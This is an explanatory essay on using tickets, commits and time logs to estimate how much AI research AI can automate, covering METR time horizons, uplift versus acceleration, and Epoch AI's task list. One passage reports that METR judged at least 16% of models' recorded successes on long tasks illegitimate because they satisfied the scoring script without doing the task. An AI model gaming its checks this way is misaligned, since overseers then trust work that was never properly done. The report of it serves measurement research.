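# What historical task-duration data can and cannot reveal about AI automation of research work

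## What work records contain and what people ask of them

Software and machine-learning teams produce several kinds of work records. They open tickets, which are entries in an issue tracker such as Jira that describe a piece of work and log its status. They save commits, which are time-stamped sets of changes to a code base, and file pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits, usually after review. Some teams also track their hours. Managers use these records to plan projects, but some researchers now use them to study how much of the work of AI research could be done by AI systems, and how much faster AI would then improve. The records are attractive because they already exist and come from real work rather than test problems, although nobody designed them to answer these questions.

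### One ticket from start to finish

In an invented example, Mara, a researcher at a small AI laboratory, creates a ticket at 10:00 on a Monday titled "Loss jumps when training resumes from a checkpoint." (Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model.) She enters an estimate of four hours and turns to other work. On the way home on Tuesday, it occurs to her that the program may not be restoring some of its internal settings when it restarts.

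She starts reading the code on Wednesday at 9:00, and an hour later she remembers to move the ticket to "In Progress". She talks the problem over with a colleague for half an hour, then spends two hours on the settings idea, finds it is wrong and deletes her changes. After lunch she spends an hour and a half on another fix. At 15:00 she starts a 20-hour test run and switches to a different project.

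On Thursday at 11:00 the results look right. Mara checks them, commits the fix at 11:45 and opens a pull request at noon. A reviewer gets to it on Friday at 16:00, reads for half an hour and asks for an automated test. Mara writes one on Monday between 9:30 and 10:00 and commits it. The reviewer spends another half hour on the review and merges the code at 11:00, which closes the ticket. When the tracker prompts Mara for her time, she enters four hours.

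The tracker now holds the creation date, the status changes, the estimate and the four hours. The code's history holds two commits, with their times and the lines they changed. The pull request holds its opening time, the reviewer's comments and the merge. None of these records include Tuesday's walk home, the conversation or the deleted attempt. The deleted attempt took a quarter of all the hours people spent on the ticket and is arguably the part that most resembles research. The 20 hours of waiting for the test run appear only as a gap between two dates, which looks the same as a weekend.

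### Active time and elapsed time

Active time is the total hours people spend working on a task. Elapsed time runs from the task's start to its close, including waiting. Mara worked for six and a half hours, her colleague for half an hour and the reviewer for one hour, so the active time was eight hours. Someone with only the records could choose among several other figures.

| Possible "duration" of the ticket | Hours |
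|---|---|
| Hours Mara logged | 4 |
| Active time of everyone involved (in no record) | 8 |
| Pull request, from opening to merge | 95 |
| From "In Progress" to the last commit | 120 |
| From "In Progress" to closing | 121 |
| From creation to closing | 169 |

Elapsed time, at 121 hours, is about fifteen times active time.

Researchers have used most of these measures of duration. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) uses the time from "In Progress" to "Resolved" to approximate how long a team needed. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 commercial code bases, combines status changes with commit times and measures up to the last commit that mentions the ticket. *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) distinguishes cycle time, the period a ticket is marked as in progress, from lead time, the whole period from request to completion.

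None of these is active time. A developer may start before changing the status, as Mara did, or leave a ticket open long after a quick job. *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025) adds that the gap between timestamps works as an estimate only if the developer handles one issue at a time. The elapsed time also includes periods when an engineer is waiting or doing other work. For that reason, *Impact of AI-tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (2024) estimates effort separately, by adding up comments, edits, commits and pull requests.

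Some teams do record active time properly. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) draws on a database of 212 projects whose developers logged the start, end and interruptions of every work session. Active time there is a sum over sessions:

active time = Σ (end − start − interruptions)

Each person's time counts, so a half-hour review with three people comes to 90 minutes. Logging this way takes discipline, and other teams avoid hours altogether. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) includes a recommendation to estimate in story points, a relative measure of size, because teams waste time on hour estimates that are often wrong.

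### Three quantities that sound alike

People who ask how much AI "automates" research may mean any of three things. The automatable share is the fraction of work, measured in tasks or hours, that AI could complete without a person doing it. Uplift is how much faster or more productive a person is with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how much faster a laboratory's or a field's results improve because of AI.

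Suppose Mara closes 50 tickets in a month of 160 working hours, and AI could have completed 40 of them. The automatable share is 80% by count. But those 40 were mostly small jobs that took her 64 hours in total, so the share is 40% by hours. If she hands them to AI and spends 24 hours writing instructions and checking the output, the same month's work takes her 96 + 24 = 120 hours, and her uplift is 160/120, or about 1.33.

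To get from there to research acceleration takes a model of how research depends on labour and on compute (the computing power available for experiments). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough one, in which the speed of AI research is proportional to

(labour speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If everyone at the laboratory has a month like Mara's and compute stays the same, research goes 1.33^0.55 ≈ 1.17 times as fast. Redwood Research also guesses that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up, so overall progress is about 11% faster. A laboratory can therefore have an automatable share of 80% and an acceleration of 11% in the same month. The exponents are guesses, and the range that Redwood Research finds plausible (0.3 to 0.7 for labour) would put the acceleration between 6% and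 15%.

An assistant can also speed up work without fully automating any ticket. If it halves the time every ticket takes but never finishes one alone, the automatable share is zero and the uplift is 2.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures of each sort. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Yet in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, partly because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale.

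These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict one another, but converting one into another is uncertain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate uplift from code output. His simplest model is U = M^β, where U is uplift, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8, which Redwood Research's exponent converts to research going about 1.8 times as fast. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. An earlier METR experiment's central estimate, which is very uncertain, was that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. With that adjustment, Kwa's uplift falls to roughly 2. He settles on about 2.5, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's own guess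 for Anthropic in April was 1.55.

The last step is even less settled. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what its staff reported in a survey. Redwood Research thinks about 5 would be enough, unless the survey measured something looser than uplift. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling due to AI, but it did see early signs of possible acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that a field needs more automation just to keep up its present pace.

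### The counterfactual

Uplift and research acceleration both compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Work records don't contain the second part, called the counterfactual. If Mara had used a coding agent and finished in two hours, her ticket would show two hours at best, and not the eight hours the work would have taken without the agent. An analyst can look for a similar ticket from before AI tools arrived, but must then argue that it really is similar.

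AI's effect can also be measured against more than one counterfactual. Redwood Research separates several questions that people conflate, including how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI for the company to be just as well off, how many times more staff it would need without AI, and how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. The answers can differ a lot, especially if AI leads people to take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) tried to address this by asking survey respondents separately about uplift in speed and uplift in value.

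One of Anthropic's examples shows why the distinction matters. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The records contain the merged fixes, but not the four years. Dividing that estimate by the time Claude took gives an enormous speed-up, but for a job that, by the company's account, would not have been done without AI.

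### Which parts of research leave records

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research in four stages. Researchers choose and rank ideas. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results and get new ideas from them.

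Designing experiments leaves the most detailed records, since code passes through commits and pull requests. Running them also leaves plenty of records, but these are mostly machine logs, which show what the computers did and not whether a researcher spent ten minutes or four hours on an overnight run. Records of analysis are less complete, because a chart or memo survives but the afternoon somebody spent puzzling over it goes unrecorded. Choosing ideas leaves very little, perhaps a line in a planning document, and usually nothing about the ideas people rejected.

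How much this matters depends on which stages of research take the most hours. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers, who described hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, and said coding and debugging took most of their time. If that is so, the records are densest where most of the hours are, which makes it easier to estimate what share of hours could be automated. But eight interviews from 2024 are limited and somewhat dated evidence. Anthropic now says its staff are shifting from writing code towards choosing problems and judging results. If that holds elsewhere, people are spending more of their hours on the stages that leave the fewest records.

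Chan and colleagues suggest software that would classify what is on a researcher's screen, so that it also records reading, meetings and checking AI output. They concede that it would miss mental effort and thinking done away from the office, and that the hours might shift because a company changed its priorities rather than because of AI. Better tracking also wouldn't show how useful the work was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The ticket for that change may have been closed months earlier. A more basic problem for outsiders is that the most informative commit logs and productivity data belong to the laboratories.

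### Three views, and where they part

Some researchers would compare the recorded durations with an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Others would group the records by kind of task, because AI can do one four-hour job well and another very badly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) drafts a list of more than sixty research tasks for this purpose. A third group would rely on measured progress or on experiments, especially randomized trials, which assign tasks or people by chance to AI or no AI. However, METR reported in February 2026 that developers were avoiding submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

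Four questions divide them, and Mara's ticket raises each one:

- Do the records measure effort? The true figure for her ticket was eight hours, and the records offer everything from 4 to 169.
- Do they keep their meaning once AI is in use? A two-hour ticket that Mara closes with a coding agent is not the same evidence as a two-hour ticket from 2021, and she may open different tickets if her manager starts counting them.
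- Do task times add up? The 40 tickets that AI could take over may have been what taught her which of the other ten to attempt.
- Do results from software carry over to research? Her bug had a fix, and a test could confirm it, whereas many research ideas simply turn out not to work.

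## The case for forecasting automation from task length

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much of its work AI could take over in the next year. It has thousands of closed tickets, covering bug fixes, data cleaning, evaluation code and unsuccessful experiments. It could sort the tickets by how long they took and compare those durations with AI's time horizon. This would be quicker than having someone read and judge every ticket, which would take so long that the judgments would start going out of date before the reader had finished.

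People who forecast automation from task length argue that length lets them compare very different jobs on one scale. AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and the decline is steady enough for length to predict success. The length of task AI can manage has also been growing on a regular trend for years. They conclude that a team's past task durations should show how much of its work AI can do now, and that the trend should give a rough date for the rest.

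### Why length might predict success

Timing a skilled person gives a way to compare the difficulty of tasks that share no natural unit, such as fixing a memory leak and cleaning up a messy data set. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for unlike tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, considers it the most useful way to make test results intuitive. Even people who have never seen the test have some idea of what a "five-hour task" involves.

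There is also a reason to expect AI to fail more often on longer tasks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 10-step job 90% of the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, and they have got better at it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of 31 sampled failures by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by the later o1.

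In the same paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded, which is a strong relationship for such a crude measure. But AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and it quickly finishes other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

Task length also doesn't predict success equally well at all lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of length. Length predicted success well over the whole range, but very little between about 2 and 30 minutes, where models were hardly more likely to fail a 25-minute task than a 3-minute one. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from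 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that much longer tasks lack similar ranges where length predicts little.

### How METR turns times into a horizon

METR published its method in March 2025 and has since enlarged the task set. The original 170 tasks came from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

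METR first times people doing the tasks. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, work in the same computing environment as the AI, and earn bonuses for finishing and for being fast. The baseline time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the baseline is two hours. If no usable human time exists, METR uses an estimate. The professionals are new to the code. On a few of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so Mara's laboratory would have to convert its logged hours before comparing them with a horizon.

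Each model then tries every task several times (about eight in the original study), running inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages the session. A script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The result doesn't depend on how long the AI takes, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for eight hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

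METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is a task's baseline time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, H is its 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls with length. When t equals H, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). With b = 0.6 that factor is 0.55, so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 35% chance of success. The fitting procedure picks the H and b that make the observed results most likely and gives less weight to tasks that have many near-duplicates.

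The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With b = 0.6 the ratio is about five, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

A 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, not an even chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Running the AI again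 will therefore often produce the same result. This also means that a laboratory might learn which of its two-hour tasks are safe to hand over, though not from their length alone.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR fits the curves without using the models' release dates, so the fits don't assume any trend. It then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitted everything, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time.

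Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An expanded set of tasks, which METR (2026) released in January, lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models were also completing the hardest tasks in the set. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

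At that end of the scale, the choice of curve starts to matter. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) re-estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this credited the model with more passes than it really had, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now fall more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to just over 7 hours.

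*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Older data already showed the faster pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for models since 2023 as a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which includes the newer estimate.

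The horizon estimates themselves are less consistent. If the 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November, longer than the horizon measured on the new tasks. Perhaps the February estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for their length. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't combine horizons from the two sets of tasks.

People who forecast from task length can reasonably reply that an error of a factor of two in the horizon shifts the forecast by only one doubling, which at present takes less than four months. The doubling time matters most, and it is less sensitive to measurement error. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the baseline times changed doubling times by less than 10%, although it changed the horizons much more.

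However, the doubling time can change. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around September 2027. They had considered a date that early possible if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, but they had only seven leading models from that period and put little confidence in it.

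### A hundred tickets

To apply this to work records, suppose a laboratory closed 100 tickets last quarter. Sixty took one hour each, thirty took four hours and ten took 40 hours, totaling 580 hours. Assume these durations are correct and already converted to METR's scale. The laboratory's AI system has an 8-hour horizon on work like this, with b = 0.6. For the four-hour tickets, log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. The other rows use the same calculation, with rounded results.

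| Length | Tickets | Total hours | Chance of success | Expected tickets completed | Hours those tickets represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 60 | 86% | 51.5 | 51 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 120 | 65% | 19.4 | 77 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 400 | 20% | 2.0 | 80 |
| All | 100 | 580 | | 73 | 209 |

The automatable share is about 73% of tickets but only 36% of hours, a gap like the one in Mara's month. The ten long tickets make up a tenth of the count but 69% of the hours, and the AI usually fails at them. Only the share of hours is relevant to how much staff time AI might free.

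Repeating the calculation with a longer horizon gives the forecast. The last column is based on the assumption that the horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Time horizon | Share of tickets | Share of hours | Months from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 73% | 36% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 81% | 47% | 3.6 |
| 32 hours | 87% | 59% | 7.2 |
| 64 hours | 92% | 70% | 10.8 |

Doubling the horizon adds only 11 or 12 percentage points to the share of hours, so that share grows much more slowly than the horizon itself. The share of tickets grows even more slowly because most of the small ones were within reach from the start. With METR's November figure of 27 hours and the same slope, the shares would be 86% of tickets and 56% of hours.

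The result depends heavily on what counts as one ticket. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Tickets may not meet this standard. If each 40-hour ticket were a bundle of ten unrelated four-hour jobs, the AI would have a 65% chance of completing each job, and the automatable share by hours would rise from 36% to 67%.

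### What a 50% success rate leaves for people

Even if an AI is expected to complete 73% of the tickets correctly, someone has to check all of them and repair or redo the failures, because nobody knows beforehand which tickets it will get right.

Suppose that checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the time the ticket would have taken by hand, that people catch every failure, and that they redo each failed ticket from scratch. Handing over the one-hour tickets saves 51 hours of work and adds 15 hours of checking. Handing over the four-hour tickets saves 77 hours and adds 30. Handing over the 40-hour tickets would save 80 hours but add 100, so the laboratory should do those by hand. Overall, it saves about 84 of the 580 hours, for an uplift of 1.17. That is a saving of 14%, compared with an automatable share by hours of 36%.

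The quarter is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. If a test suite can check the work in minutes, the saving comes close to the full 36%. A failed attempt may also leave useful work, such as a diagnosis or half of the code, so nobody has to start from scratch. But people don't catch every failure. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes to be illegitimate because the model had satisfied the scoring script without properly doing the task. A laboratory with an equally simple test would have accepted that work.

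METR (2026), a January note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, says that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. On the invented laboratory's curve, the 98% horizon is about five minutes, which would exclude all 100 tickets. The five-minute figure is only an illustration, since METR thinks measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, far more than it has.

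The note also points out, as the 100-ticket calculation does not, that as AI improves it may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each rescue takes longer. Estimating a speed-up from a horizon requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and fixing on a task of a given length with a given model. Closed tickets rarely contain that information, so the note suggests using logs from coding tools or screen recordings.

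### Success by length in real use

METR's curve comes from tests. In a January report on what it calls economic primitives, Anthropic (2026) looked for the same relationship in ordinary use. It sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million transcripts from its API, which is mostly used by businesses to build Claude into their own software. The data came from November 2025, when most usage was of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude itself read the transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether it had succeeded.

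Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. The Decoder, reporting on the same study, gave API success rates of roughly 60% for tasks under one hour and 45% for tasks over five hours. The rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, whereas METR's tests put the model's horizon at about 2 hours.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Users break a large job into steps and correct Claude along the way, so a "19-hour task" in the app may be a long series of short ones with a person in charge. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage. Both explanations make the figures less useful for Mara's laboratory, which wants to know what would happen to *all* of its tickets, including those nobody has thought of giving to an AI. Claude also graded its own work from the conversation alone, so its grades don't reflect whether the code broke later.

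The report does support weighting tasks by both hours and success. Anthropic calculated how much of each occupation Claude could cover, weighting tasks by how long they take and how often Claude succeeds at them. Software developers came out relatively less affected than a simple count of tasks suggested, and data entry keyers more affected. Allowing for failures also lowered Anthropic's estimate of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using success rates from Claude.ai, or 1.0 using those from the API.

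*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found an even flatter curve. Experienced workers judged answers from 41 language models to more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In roughly half of the job families, length made no statistically detectable difference.

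If research tickets behaved like that, the gap between counting tickets and counting hours would almost disappear. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models succeeded at about 70% of 1.5-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. With that success rate and their slope, the invented laboratory's AI would complete 69% of its tickets, accounting for 64% of its hours. The steepness of the curve therefore matters as much as the horizon, and a laboratory can't determine the steepness from its own records.

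A flat curve also means that a small improvement at every task length produces a very large increase in the length that can be completed at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues report that this length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, even though the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from 60% to 70% in more than a year. They estimate that failure rates halve every two to three years.

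METR's steeper curve is probably the better guide for tickets like Mara's, because her fix either stopped the loss from jumping or it didn't, and one wrong step could ruin it. The O\*NET answers were text that a reader could accept despite some flaws. Workers' estimates of task length are also rough, and errors in the durations make any fitted curve flatter than the true one. But a ticket to write up last month's results may be more like the O\*NET tasks.

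### The objection from messy tasks

People who post METR's graph online often imply that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Critics reply that METR's tasks are much tidier than office work. A script can score every task, no colleagues or competitors are involved, the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. AI is better suited to a job with a clear goal and a test than to an equally long one that begins with finding out what the client meant.

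METR's data support the critics on this point. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length.

METR replies that AI performance has improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into two groups by messiness, they found no sign of a plateau in the messier group. If that holds generally, messiness delays automation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a messy ticket is as hard for AI as a tidy one eight times as long. Messy work is then three doublings behind, which is 11 months at the current pace or 21 months at the pace METR measured in 2025. A laboratory could still forecast from its past task durations by adding that delay.

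This is a good reply, but the tasks behind it limit how far it applies. A script could score even the messier tasks, so the comparison was between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones. METR has since found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November the models METR tested were also still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

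The comparison also dates from early 2025, and the doubling time has since halved from seven months. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so developers can train models on them directly. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check automatically. If AI is still improving at the old rate on messy work, the 11-month delay in the example becomes 21 months, and the gap between AI performance on tidy and messy work grows with every new model.

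## The case for sorting research work by kind of task

Suppose the task tracker at Mara's laboratory shows two closed tickets that each took four hours. For one, an engineer moved an evaluation script to a new version of a software library and could check the work by running the script. For the other, Mara read charts and argued with colleagues to decide whether a change to the training recipe that had helped a small model was worth trying on a large one. Nobody knew for a month whether she had made the right decision.

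On the invented laboratory's curve, AI has a 65% chance of completing either task. People who want to sort records by kind of task think that figure may be wrong for both. They argue that a team should first find out how its researchers spend their time, then track how much of each activity AI has taken over.

Each of the thirty tickets represents four hours of work. If AI succeeds at 95% of the twenty that resemble the script and 5% of the ten that resemble the recipe decision, its average success rate is still 65%. If the laboratory hands over all thirty and spends an hour checking each, it saves 48 hours. If it hands over only the twenty script-like tickets, it saves 56, because it avoids ten hours of checking answers that are nearly always wrong.

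The forecasts differ more. The curve predicts 92% success on four-hour tickets once the time horizon reaches 64 hours. But success on the script-like tickets is already almost as high as it can get, so if AI gets no better at recipe decisions, the laboratory's success rate won't rise above about 68%. These success rates are invented and probably too extreme. Still, GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length suggest that something other than length matters considerably. The kind of task may or may not explain those results.

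A single ticket can also mix kinds of work. Anthropic finds that in a typical coding session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Over the seven months of data, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half and usage shifted towards more end-to-end work, changes that durations alone wouldn't reveal.

Researchers were already dividing up their work this way in Owen's 2024 interviews for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Some participants' descriptions implied that AI might automate half of their working hours. AI could do that without ever choosing a hypothesis, since coding and debugging took most of the participants' time. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the participants were judging AI by that year's tools.

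### Epoch AI's task list

In Epoch AI's June 2026 proposal, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho complain that forecasters extend the trends they can measure easily, such as computing power or time horizons, and hope that these track what they care about. They point out that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. With a list of everything AI research involves, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

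Economists usually get such lists from O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 US jobs. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. One is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Both four-hour tickets fit that description, and so does nearly everything else Mara does at work. Because O\*NET covers the whole economy, it can't describe one small, new profession in much more detail.

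Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers the work between a prepared experiment and its final results, as well as running models for the public. It has three parts: monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing those that go wrong, maintaining large clusters of machines, and keeping the systems that serve users stable. Mara's 20-hour test run would belong to the first part.

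The list splits a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divides work that needs research taste especially finely, because people disagree about how well AI does it. One example of such work is deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, as Mara had to. The list isn't arranged by stage of model development, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

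They then rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column applies the scale to Mara's ticket about the jumping loss.

| Level | Role of AI | On Mara's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Mara traces the fault by hand |
| 1 | Marginal | She asks AI to look up how a function works |
| 2 | Assists | AI suggests code, and she drives and reviews all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | She says where the fault lies, AI writes the fix and the test, and she fits them together |
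| 4 | Leads | She asks AI to stop the loss from jumping, corrects its course once and approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI notices the jump, fixes it and merges the fix |

The paper describes its ratings as quite subjective. The boundary between levels 3 and 4, for example, depends on how closely a person directed the work. If Mara's request includes her hunch about the settings, one rater could call that close direction and another a high-level request with a hint.

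The share of tasks that AI has automated also depends on how finely the list is divided. Suppose AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25%. If an editor splits five of those 15 into three tasks each, AI leads 25 of 70, or 36%, though nobody's work has changed. Epoch AI's splitting rule gives the editor a reason not to split those five if AI took over all their parts together. But applying the rule requires guessing how automation will proceed, and the extra detail on matters of taste probably lowers the share for now.

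A laboratory might automate its research without automating every task on the list. People write memos so that colleagues can follow their results, but AI systems may have other ways to share results, so memo-writing may never need to be automated. New tasks will also appear. Epoch AI allows that future AI might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, and a list based on human workflows would then miss most of what was happening. Epoch AI also doesn't know which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, since a few remaining tasks could hold up the rest.

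These limits are serious for forecasting from the list, but they matter less for describing research as people do it today. The bigger gap there is data, because even a perfect list only names the kinds of task. Somebody still has to measure how well AI performs each kind and how much time the work takes.

### Tracking hours by activity

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed screen-tracking software that would measure how much time researchers spend on each kind of task. (Kwon worked on both projects.) The software would use eight categories for ordinary research work: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, meeting colleagues, and setting up infrastructure and tools. Three more categories cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what they produce, and debugging them. A company would report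 the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each activity.

Such a tracker would have recorded the two hours that Mara spent on the fix she later deleted, but it would probably have filed them under writing and debugging code, along with the half hour she spent on a routine test. Both involved typing code, although the fix was a guess about why the model misbehaved and the test was a formality. Screen activity is therefore only a rough guide to the kind of task, and somebody would still need to match the hours to a finer list like Epoch AI's.

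The tracker is mainly meant to detect a shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI. Chan and colleagues would consider a large shift strong evidence of automation. For example, Mara might spend 20 hours a week writing code and 2 hours reviewing an AI agent's code in January, then 6 hours writing and 14 reviewing by August. Her total would fall only from 22 hours to 20, so a time sheet with a single line for "coding" would show little change.

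But the 14 hours could mean that the agent writes far more code than Mara did, all of which needs review, or that it writes bad code and she spends her days finding the mistakes. The paper also proposes tracking defects in AI-generated work, how people reviewed that work, and when the defects were found. With both the hours and the defect records, a company could better guess which was happening.

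Review time can also stop rising while automation continues. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees were instead turning to building tools to make the agents' work visible and monitoring their pipelines, which the researchers call "meta-work".

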